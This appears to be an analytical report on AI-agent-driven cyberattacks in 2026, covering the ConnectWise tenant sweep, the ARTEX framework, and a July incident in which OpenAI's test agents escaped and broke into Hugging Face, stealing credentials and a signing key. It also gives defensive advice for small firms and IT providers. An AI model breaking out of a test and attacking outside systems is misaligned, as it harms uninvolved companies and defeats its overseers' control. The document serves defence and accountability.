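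The second use is hard to reconcile with what Huntress saw. At 2,900 attempts per minute, trying each tenant once would take 47 seconds. According to IntelFusions, Huntress saw the sign-ins arrive a few seconds apart over two hours and 21 minutes. Spread evenly over that time, 2,250 attempts would come every 3.8 seconds, or 16 per minute, which fits Huntress's description. The attackers may have tried some tenants repeatedly, and Huntress may have seen only part of the activity. Still, the rate of 2,900 per minute probably describes the failed password guessing, and not the successful attack, which seems to have run at less than 1% of that speed.

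The attackers guessed passwords quickly but crudely, with more than 1,000 failed attempts on each of 48 accounts. Lockouts, which automatically block logins after too many wrong passwords, stopped nearly 98% of the attempts, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). This long-established defence stopped the fastest part of the campaign without needing anyone to react. The slower part succeeded because the attackers already had a valid credential.

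The time from choosing a target to controlling it is a better measure of the threat. Microsoft found that most of Storm-0940's attempts since September had failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access in less than three hours. The sweep of ConnectWise's customers took place between about 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. US Eastern time, and ConnectWise suspended the service two days later. If a provider's staff investigate alerts by hand during office hours, they would have started after the sweep had finished.

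This is good evidence for Hanslovan's claim that manual security work can't keep up. It is weaker evidence that AI is the reason, since a simple program could have made 16 sign-ins a minute at night. AI would matter more after the sign-ins, if agents could decide what to do inside hundreds of different tenants without waiting for a person.

### Telling an agent from a person with automated tools

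Microsoft says that AI agents carried out the attack. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, describes the company's data as consistent with that finding, but calls the activity it saw "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". A script is a prepared list of instructions for a computer, and security staff normally use "operator" for a person, so the description would also fit a human attacker using ordinary scripts. Huntress has a commercial interest in AI threats, so its restraint deserves some weight.

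Both accounts could be correct, since a person could direct ARTEX's agents while the agents write or run scripts. Attackers give ARTEX instructions in ordinary language, according to a summary of an FBI alert of 13 November that the security firm Arete published alongside *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*. Somebody at Storm-0940 presumably decided whom to attack and what to look for. Whether this was an autonomous compromise depends on whether a person or the agents chose the later steps.

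A victim's logs seldom show whether a person or an AI agent chose each action, because they record only what the attacker did, when, and from which address. Very fast activity rules out a person typing each command, but it could come from a script, as could activity that continues all night. Huntress thought the steady pace of the ConnectWise sign-ins came from a script working through a list of targets. An agent that had to try 2,250 tenants might well use such a script too, because running a model for each sign-in would be slow and expensive.

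The attacker's reaction to something unexpected is more revealing. When a step fails, a simple script stops or repeats itself, while an agent can read the error and try something else that suits the system. If an attack involved different, sensible choices in hundreds of tenants within minutes, an AI system probably made them.

Microsoft reports that in some tenants, agents signed in, then surveyed the customer's accounts and changed access rights. This is the strongest public evidence that AI did more than repeat a prepared action. It is not conclusive, because a script can contain several prepared routes, and a person could have taken over in the few tenants that looked valuable. Comparing the exact steps across tenants would help, since identical sequences would suggest a script and sequences that changed with each customer's setup would suggest an agent.

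Timing can also be consistent with either a person or an AI agent making the decisions. Suspicious activity began in one customer's tenant at 03:44 UTC on 15 October, two and a half hours before the main sweep. A person may have tested the access on one customer before approving the rest, but a careful agent might do the same.

Huntress's review of 2025 listed odd comments, text in unexpected languages and copying errors as signs that AI had written a script left by an attacker. Investigators can learn little from these signs about who ran the script. Traces of ARTEX are more informative because its developer built it to run whole tests. However, its users can still intervene as often as they like. Microsoft's phrase "little needed human interaction" describes what the framework can do, but Storm-0940 may have supervised it more closely.

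Microsoft connected the attack to Storm-0940 by matching network addresses, which is evidence of who was responsible but does not show how much the AI decided. Neither Kapko nor Greig reports how the group obtained the ConnectWise credential. If a person stole or bought it, a human carried out the step that the rest of the attack depended on.

ConnectWise had reported the general problem in March, before it became a victim. The company found that AI often does not show up clearly in incident data, according to SecurityBrief's *MSPs warned as cyber criminals weaponise trusted access* (2026). Investigators had mostly seen AI's effects, such as more convincing phishing messages.

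The best evidence of a person's involvement is on the attacker's side, in the instructions the person gave and the reasoning the model produced. METR and Redwood could study the July agents' motives because OpenAI had kept their transcripts. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers used Anthropic's tool, so the company was well placed to see how they divided the work between people and AI. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private server leaves no such record with an AI company. Unless the police seize the server or the attacker leaves it exposed, investigators may never learn how much a person was involved.

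Even good records can mislead, as when Hugging Face's logs made hundreds of agents look like a single intruder.

Microsoft's finding that agents took part in the ConnectWise attack is credible because the company can see sign-ins across all its customers, attackers had used the same framework elsewhere, and Huntress's data does not contradict it. The public evidence does not establish how independent the agents were. In March, Microsoft said that people still controlled targeting, objectives and deployment, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*. The reports on ConnectWise do not show that people had stopped choosing targets and objectives by October. It is more likely that they let agents handle more of the steps in between.

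### How one free tool spread

ARTEX's developer published it on GitHub earlier in 2026. By early October, attackers had used it against financial institutions in South Korea and Japan. The security company Zscaler later found attacks involving ARTEX in dozens of industries and several countries, Greig reported.

On 8 October, the developer said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and announced that there would be no more public versions. A week later, Storm-0940 targeted ConnectWise's customers. Ending public releases does not disable existing copies, which will become more capable as users connect them to newer models, including open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones.

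When Arete wrote about ARTEX, it was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host the framework. This suggests that ARTEX had spread well beyond Storm-0940, but the figure is not a count of attackers, since one group can use many addresses and some may belong to legitimate testers. Arete says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, and that a separate group, Storm-3358, was behind the attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

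Arete also found that ARTEX can set off many alerts, but works quickly enough that defenders have little time to coordinate before an attacker succeeds. It can also keep trying after most of its attempts have failed, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A tool that accepts plain instructions should let less skilled people attempt more complicated attacks, but how much skill it replaces is uncertain. Arete concluded from an earlier campaign against FortiGate firewalls that AI could make attackers more efficient at scale but did not replace technical skill. The ConnectWise case doesn't show how much skill ARTEX replaces, because Storm-0940 has been active since 2021 and its members were presumably skilled before they had the tool.

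### Official figures and warnings

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

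The NCSC called the increase in attacks "marked" but gave no figure, so attacks could have grown by a quarter or tripled. Its reassurance also covers only the attacks it knows about. Noisy attacks are easier to notice than quiet ones, and probably easier to stop, so attacks overall may be somewhat worse than the ones the NCSC knows about.

The NCSC may be right that known methods are enough. However, many of the businesses at risk depend on somebody else to apply them. Good practice at ConnectWise might have protected the credential, but a small accountancy firm could not have protected it through its own security measures.

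Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, more than seven times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The increase in reports may have causes other than AI. One break-in at a supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file reports, so a few large incidents could account for much of the total. A break-in reported in October may also have happened months earlier. After attacks on banks make the news, more companies check their systems, find old intrusions and report them. A newly discovered flaw in popular software can also increase reports, whether or not attackers use AI to exploit it.

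More detailed figures could distinguish between these explanations. Counting by the date of each break-in would remove the effect of late reports, and grouping reports by shared supplier would show how many separate attacks there were. If companies had become more willing to report, reports of lost laptops and misdirected emails should have risen as well. If AI agents were responsible, the rise should be concentrated in unauthorised access, and more of those cases should contain traces of tools such as ARTEX.

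AI probably contributed to the Japanese increase, since attackers were using ARTEX against Japanese institutions in the same period. An eightfold rise would also be large if only reporting habits had changed. But the published totals are not enough to determine how much of the increase AI caused or whether the AI systems acted without direction.

The FBI followed its November alert on ARTEX with a broader warning on 5 December. AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals, around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). "Targeting" includes attempts that fail, and "AI-enabled" could describe anything from an AI-written email to an attack run by agents.

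These accounts agree on when the rise began. Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote that "a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks" had been under way since early October and that ConnectWise was "one of many". This agreement makes a real increase more likely, but the accounts are not fully independent, because Western security agencies and large technology companies share information and several of them were watching the same tool.

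### Whether OpenAI's forecasts have come true

In August, OpenAI forecast in its technical report that AI-driven attacks would become routine, and Chris Lehane, who leads its public policy work, said much the same in the Guardian. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells security products and was explaining an embarrassing failure. The forecast can still be checked against events, but the answer depends on which kind of attack is meant.

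| Evidence since 2025 | Speed or volume | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | About 30 targets | Strong, after a person chose the targets |
| Storm-0940's password guessing | More than 151,000 failures in four days | Weak, since nearly all met a lockout |
| ConnectWise attack | More than 2,250 tenants tried | Moderate, from the steps Microsoft attributes to agents |
| NCSC statement | A "marked rise", with no figure | Weak |
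| Japanese breach reports | 830 in 16 days | None |
| FBI warning of 5 December | Campaigns in several sectors worldwide | Unclear |

The forecast was largely right within about two months if it meant that attackers would regularly use AI agents. State groups and criminals were both using ARTEX by November, and two governments had issued warnings about AI-assisted attacks. If it meant that AI systems would regularly plan and carry out break-ins without direction, there is much less evidence for it. Most of that evidence concerns the number or speed of attacks. Only the 2025 campaign and the ConnectWise attack provide direct evidence of AI choosing its own steps, and the 2025 campaign happened before OpenAI made its forecast.

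The events of the autumn more closely fit Frank Teruel's prediction of cheaper, faster versions of existing attacks. The NCSC described almost exactly that in November. Storm-0940 guessed passwords and used a stolen credential, whereas OpenAI's agents had found unknown flaws.

That difference may not last, because nothing stops a group that already runs agents from giving them a stronger model. It may also be smaller than it looks, since some of the autumn's attacks may have been more autonomous than anyone can yet prove. Investigators can count sign-ins and breach reports within days, but to establish that an agent made its own decisions, they need records that attackers rarely leave behind.

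## What the warning asks of small businesses and their IT providers

A dental practice whose systems fail on a Saturday night needs someone to notice the intruder and stop the attack. Knowing whether a person or an AI agent chose the intruder's steps helps it little. McKerchar argues in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that defenders should do much the same thing against either kind of intruder. Hanslovan's other three claims are about the practical problem of noticing and stopping attacks. He said that people working at human speed cannot keep up, that managed service providers matter more than before, and that everyone has been drafted.

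### A weekend at human speed

The claim about speed can be tested against the timeline of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and OpenAI says they had administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. If a smaller firm suffered the same attack but didn't check its alerts until 09:00 UTC on Monday, its staff would start nearly 41 hours after the first command and about 28 hours after the agents gained that access. By then, the agents at Hugging Face had also taken passwords for production databases and copied private code. A New York firm that opened at nine local time would start another four hours later.

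Hugging Face had a security team and automated detection, yet it did not expel the agents until about five hours after this imaginary firm would have opened. Buying better tools is therefore not enough. Three common measures would each have changed part of the outcome.

The first is an alert that reaches someone at any hour. A person who saw a serious alert at 16:07 and acted within half an hour would have had at least six hours left before the agents controlled the clusters. But the person on call sees only the alerts that the software sends. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but the system did not rate them as critical. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the company's AI tools linked the signals and then failed to alert the on-call team. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, adds that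 each early probe looked too minor to pass on to a person.

Software can also isolate a suspicious machine from the network without waiting for anyone. At 16:07 the agents were running commands on one server, and within two hours on several. Isolating the first server within minutes would have slowed them down, but they could still have used the same flaw on another. They eventually ran code on 41 servers. Isolation would also not have cancelled the production credentials they had stolen at 04:38 that morning, before their first command. In the ConnectWise attack, customers had no infected machine to isolate, because the intruders signed in to cloud accounts with a supplier's credential.

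Short-lived credentials, which expire after perhaps an hour, can limit some attacks that isolation doesn't stop. The agents took a key to Hugging Face's private network at 20:18 on Saturday and used it to connect an outside computer at 22:59 on Sunday, almost 27 hours later. A one-hour key would have expired by then. But the agents shared the first production credentials within half an hour of stealing them, when even one-hour credentials could still have worked. An intruder who still controls a machine can also often request a new credential. According to noze, the agents also stole a signing key, which let them issue valid short-lived credentials.

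These times support Hanslovan's narrower claim about teams that investigate by hand. They don't show that no human could keep up. The agents needed hours to take control, so one person with a clear alert and the authority to act could have interrupted them. The same is true of the attacks in which Storm-0940 gained privileged access in less than three hours. That is enough time to respond if someone is on call at night, rather than reading the alerts the next morning.

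Small firms already needed security cover at night and on weekends because criminals have long attacked when offices are closed. AI makes that cover more important. Microsoft, quoted by Burke, says agents can work through weekends and holidays while trying several routes at once. Lee adds that they do not pause between the phases of an attack or slow down after failures. Dustin Bolander, the Texas provider, told Burke that AI had removed "any margin of error" for providers with weak security basics, who could once make some mistakes and get by on luck.

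### Humans in the lead

In *What comes next*, a Huntress blog post published around the time of the interview, Hanslovan promises to keep "humans in the lead", with analysts, researchers and engineers setting the direction and checking the work against evidence while AI helps them move faster. The industry usually speaks of "humans in the loop", which he takes to mean that a person somewhere in the chain signs off on the machine's work, and he thinks this will no longer be good enough.

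This is compatible with saying that no human will keep up, because the two apply to different stages of a response. In the first minutes, software can disconnect a laptop or disable an account under rules that people wrote in advance. Over the next hours, a person finds out whether the attack was real, looks for what the software missed and decides when to reconnect. People can review each disconnection soon afterwards without slowing the response, but requiring their approval beforehand would bring back the delay that automation removes.

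People are also needed because AI can misread the evidence. Hanslovan describes security vendors that rely only on AI and report an ordinary login as an advanced campaign or blame a real event on an invented culprit. An expert then has to persuade a frightened customer that the attack never happened. These vendors compete with his analysts, so he has a reason to criticise them, and he gives no figures. But he also says that Huntress could make the same mistakes. In August, METR and Redwood similarly had to correct an AI model's account of what the July agents had done.

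It is less certain how long people will stay in the lead. In the same post, Hanslovan says Huntress will become "an autonomous, end-to-end security platform". The company says its current AI system investigates every alert alongside its analysts. As alerts increase, analysts will have less time to check each conclusion, and their checks could become the kind of sign-off that Hanslovan criticises. Customers could ask what share of automatic actions a person reviews, and how soon.

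### When the defence shuts down the customer

Since October, Huntress has let its software do more on its own. A company announcement of 5 November, *Huntress Unleashes Wave of Agentic Security Platform Innovations* (IT Business Net, 2026), describes a feature that looks for suspicious sign-ins by applications, the kind of access the ConnectWise attackers used. The feature disables a compromised application automatically, without waiting for the managed service provider.

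That could have stopped much of the damage in October, but it could also disable a healthy backup or payroll system. Isolating a server is more disruptive than isolating one employee's laptop because it can close a shop or cancel a day's appointments, and the firm may have nobody on site who can fix it.

Huntress says it watches 6 million endpoints, meaning computers and servers, at nearly 300,000 businesses, or about 20 per business. If its software wrongly isolated one endpoint in 100,000 each day, Huntress would have 60 false alarms a day to sort out, but a business with 20 machines would have one about every 14 years. Most owners should accept that risk in return for protection at night. If the rate were one in 1,000, the same business would have a machine wrongly isolated every seven weeks and would probably switch the feature off. Huntress does not give the real rate in its announcement,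 although that rate largely determines whether automatic isolation is worth having.

That calculation treats the errors as independent, but some will not be. Another new feature blocks the internet infrastructure behind a confirmed attack the same day, for every eligible customer that has opted in. If legitimate users share that infrastructure, one mistaken judgement could lock out staff at thousands of businesses at once. An attacker who understood the rules might deliberately trigger such a block.

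Firms can limit these risks by deciding beforehand what the software may do. For example, it could isolate any laptop immediately but give a person ten minutes to object before disconnecting the server that runs the appointments. OpenAI's new rule on pausing tests after a serious alert works similarly. A small firm would also need a phone number that someone answers on Sundays and a way to keep working on paper until the systems return.

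### Why a provider is both a protection and a risk

Most small firms cannot staff a night shift, so they would have to buy this cover from a provider. Hanslovan argues that providers matter more, partly because they can see activity across many businesses. In October, a business checking its own records would have found a sign-in from a backup product it had approved, but anyone watching hundreds of businesses could have seen the product sign in to one after another, a few seconds apart.

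When Huntress sees a campaign hit 300 companies, Hanslovan wants Huntress to protect millions of others before the attack reaches them. He calls this "herd immunity". The main ConnectWise sweep lasted two hours and 21 minutes. If the sign-ins were evenly spaced, blocking them everywhere after 30 minutes would have protected 79% of the targets, and blocking them after two hours would have protected 15%. Blocking them later that day, after the sweep had ended, would have protected none.

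This argument is stronger for Huntress than for the providers he was addressing. A provider with 40 customers might have seen only a few of the October sign-ins, or none. Its importance depends more on knowing the customer than on seeing many attacks. It knows, for example, that the strange login from Portugal is the bookkeeper on holiday, and it can telephone the owner and rebuild the computers. A small business may therefore need both kinds of company.

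The same position makes a provider an attractive target. SecureWorld's *Why Managed Service Providers Are Now Ground Zero for Attacks* reports ConnectWise's findings from 2025 that providers hold powerful remote-access tools, run many customers on shared infrastructure and may have fewer security staff than a large company, so one break-in can reach dozens or hundreds of businesses. Using the same access methods and administrative habits for every customer lets a provider keep its prices low, but SecurityBrief US, citing ConnectWise's following report, adds that it also makes it easier for an attack to spread.

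Attackers exploited this before they had AI agents. In January 2025, according to Sophos, a convincing email tricked an administrator at a provider into giving up the login to its remote-support tool, and a ransomware group then attacked the provider's customers. In November 2026, intruders used the same product, ConnectWise's ScreenConnect, to break into at least six providers. They reached 286 endpoints in 47 organisations, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations*. Lojo (2026), in *Huntress Warns of ScreenConnect Attacks Across MSPs*, puts the endpoint count at 288 and names Huntress as the company that reported the attacks. The case illustrates both sides of the argument, because the attackers spread through providers and a company watching many of them raised the alarm.

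Security companies can also be exposed through their suppliers. In June 2026, a criminal group stole Huntress's data from Salesforce, a service for managing customer records, after a breach at Klue, a supplier. TechNadu's *Klue Supply Chain Breach* reports that Huntress staff learned of the theft from extortion emails on 16 June. Stolen sales records are far less dangerous than control of customers' computers, but Huntress was exposed through another company's failure about a month before Hugging Face was.

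A customer cannot remove this risk by choosing a careful provider, because the access that lets a provider repair computers at any hour also lets it damage them. The provider can limit how far a break-in spreads by using separate credentials for each customer and requiring a second person to approve commands that affect many customers at once. Both measures make its work slower and more expensive. A customer can keep one backup that the provider's ordinary tools cannot reach. This would have helped in October, when intruders got in through ConnectWise's backup service, which was then unavailable for 11 days.

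### Who gains from the warning

Huntress has a direct interest in Hanslovan's message. Contrary Research reports that the company struggled to find customers until it committed to selling mainly through managed service providers and similar firms. When he tells providers that AI attacks make them more important, he is praising the businesses that sell his product. In his post, he also sets a goal of growing from 270,000 protected businesses to more than a million.

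CRN promises its viewers guidance on what "channel partners truly need to focus on next", and those partners earn money by selling security. Chris Cagnazzi of Presidio called such incidents an opportunity and told Alspach that they prompt clients to say "We have to do something now". In the same article, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen tells investors that the incident increases demand for cybersecurity. All three were unlikely to tell this audience that its customers could safely wait.

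Hanslovan's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, and there is much less of it for his claim about providers than for his claim about speed. The times that support his claim about speed come from OpenAI and Hugging Face, neither of which gains when a small business hires Huntress. Microsoft's October findings also support it, although Microsoft sells security products itself. Providers clearly have useful knowledge, but no one has shown that small firms with a provider suffer less from AI-driven attacks than similar firms without one.

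Huntress's response to the ConnectWise attack is mixed evidence for its service. It quickly published its findings, which helped both customers and competitors. But it added automatic shutdown of compromised applications only after the attack, and the feature requires a certain level of Microsoft licence, which some of the smallest businesses may not have. Buyers could judge the service better if Huntress published how long it takes to contain an intruder at weekends and how often it disconnects a healthy machine.

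### Where the advice agrees

Chris Krebs, who ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA during the first Trump administration, told Axios that security leaders should be able to tell their boards whether they would notice an AI at work in their systems and whether they could stop it quickly. The second question is more useful for a small business. Even Microsoft and Huntress had trouble telling how much of the October attack AI carried out, and McKerchar argues that the same signals reveal both human and AI intruders, so a firm that can spot any intruder has mostly answered the first question. Answering the second means naming someone who is allowed to disconnect the business from the internet and making sure that person can do it at night.

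The advice of other parties overlaps more than their interests would suggest.

| Who | What they sell or do | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models and security products | Several independent controls, and AI agents that keep testing them |
| SANS Internet Storm Center | Threat monitoring, for a training organisation | Minimal access rights, short-lived credentials, a watch on accounts used by software |
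| McKerchar | Sophos security products | Fewer routes in, tight control of accounts, blocking common methods of attack |
| Rapid7 | Security products | Minimal access for systems that process outside data, alerts when they read credentials |
| Huntress | Monitoring by AI and analysts | Automation that people direct, and intelligence shared between customers |

Nearly all of them recommend limiting what each account or system can reach. This advice deserves the most trust, because a firm can follow much of it without buying anything. noze suggests first asking which accounts have the highest level of rights, and why. Asking this at Hugging Face might have exposed the shared account that gave the agents control of several clusters. A small firm could ask the same about its Microsoft 365 administrators and every outside application it has approved.

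The advisers disagree about whether such basics are enough. McKerchar says the basics still decide the outcome, and the UK's cybersecurity agency judged in November that good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, warns that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. The alliance, a non-profit, also sells training on the subject.

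The July attack partly supports both sides. Better control of accounts would have kept the agents out of most of Hugging Face's systems, but it would not have closed the unknown flaws they used to get in. Basic measures mainly affect how far an intruder gets, while monitoring affects how long it stays. McKerchar reassures readers that the attack was loud and that existing detection caught it, but the agents still had 46 hours on the servers. He also expects AI to struggle with stealth, yet he describes an attacker who used a dozen agents to test ways of evading security software. That work covered nearly 80 test modules and took days instead of weeks.

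Some recommendations suit large companies better than small ones. OpenAI wants organisations to have their own AI agents attack their systems continuously, to check that the defences still hold. A firm with 20 computers has nobody to supervise that, and McKerchar warns that an agent sent to test a company's systems may also attack its suppliers. It is also the IT provider's job to keep an open-weight model ready in case commercial models refuse to analyse an attack.

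Decoys are more practical. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Employees have no reason to use a fake password, so an alarm triggered by one is very likely to be genuine. The July agents collected dozens of credentials and tested many of them, so they might well have tried a fake one. Such an alarm would have helped with the main failure at Hugging Face, where the signals existed but the system did not treat them as urgent. A decoy cannot detect an intruder who never touches it, such as one who logs in with a supplier's valid credential and goes straight to the email.

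A small business could cover most of this by asking its provider who answers an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, what that person may disconnect without calling the owner, what happens to the business if someone breaks into the provider, and when anyone last restored the business's files from a backup. A provider that cannot answer these questions is a poor choice whether or not attackers use AI.

### What "drafted" leaves out

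Hanslovan's word describes the position of small businesses fairly well, since they have to pay for protection against a threat they did not choose. But people who are drafted fight an enemy, whereas the threat in July came from an AI company that had lost control of its own test after ignoring or missing several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised.

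One way to divide responsibility is to assign each harm to whoever could most easily have prevented it. For the attack on Hugging Face, that was plainly OpenAI, which could have closed the message board in May or stopped the test in June. For the ConnectWise attack, it was probably ConnectWise, which held the credential. When an intruder enters through a provider's remote-support tool, the provider usually had the best chance to prevent it. By this test, the small business is responsible for its own passwords, approvals and backups, and for choosing its suppliers with some care.

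Criminals who run open-weight models are a harder case. The developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it, so its main chance to prevent harm is to test, before release, what the model would let an attacker do. After release, most of the work does fall on the people under attack, and "drafted" describes their position better.

OpenAI's language also spreads the responsibility widely. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world", and in its technical report it urged organisations in every industry to upgrade their defences. This is sensible advice because other models will soon have similar abilities. OpenAI has also accepted duties of its own, including stricter isolation and slowing development when its safeguards fall behind, but these are promises it made to itself. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response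 Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, says that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

It is also unclear who pays for the damage. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure after the attack, according to Lee, who lists liability as an open question. The Cloud Security Alliance lists insurance as another. A small business could need an answer quickly, because its insurer might dispute a claim for damage by an AI agent that nobody had told to attack. The bills before Congress deal mainly with reporting, audits and shutdown powers, and would do little to compensate victims.

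A business can negotiate duties into its contract with an IT provider and leave if the provider ignores them. It has no such contract with an AI laboratory whose agents break into its systems, and it may never have heard of the laboratory. Only courts, regulators and legislators can impose duties on the laboratory for the business's benefit.
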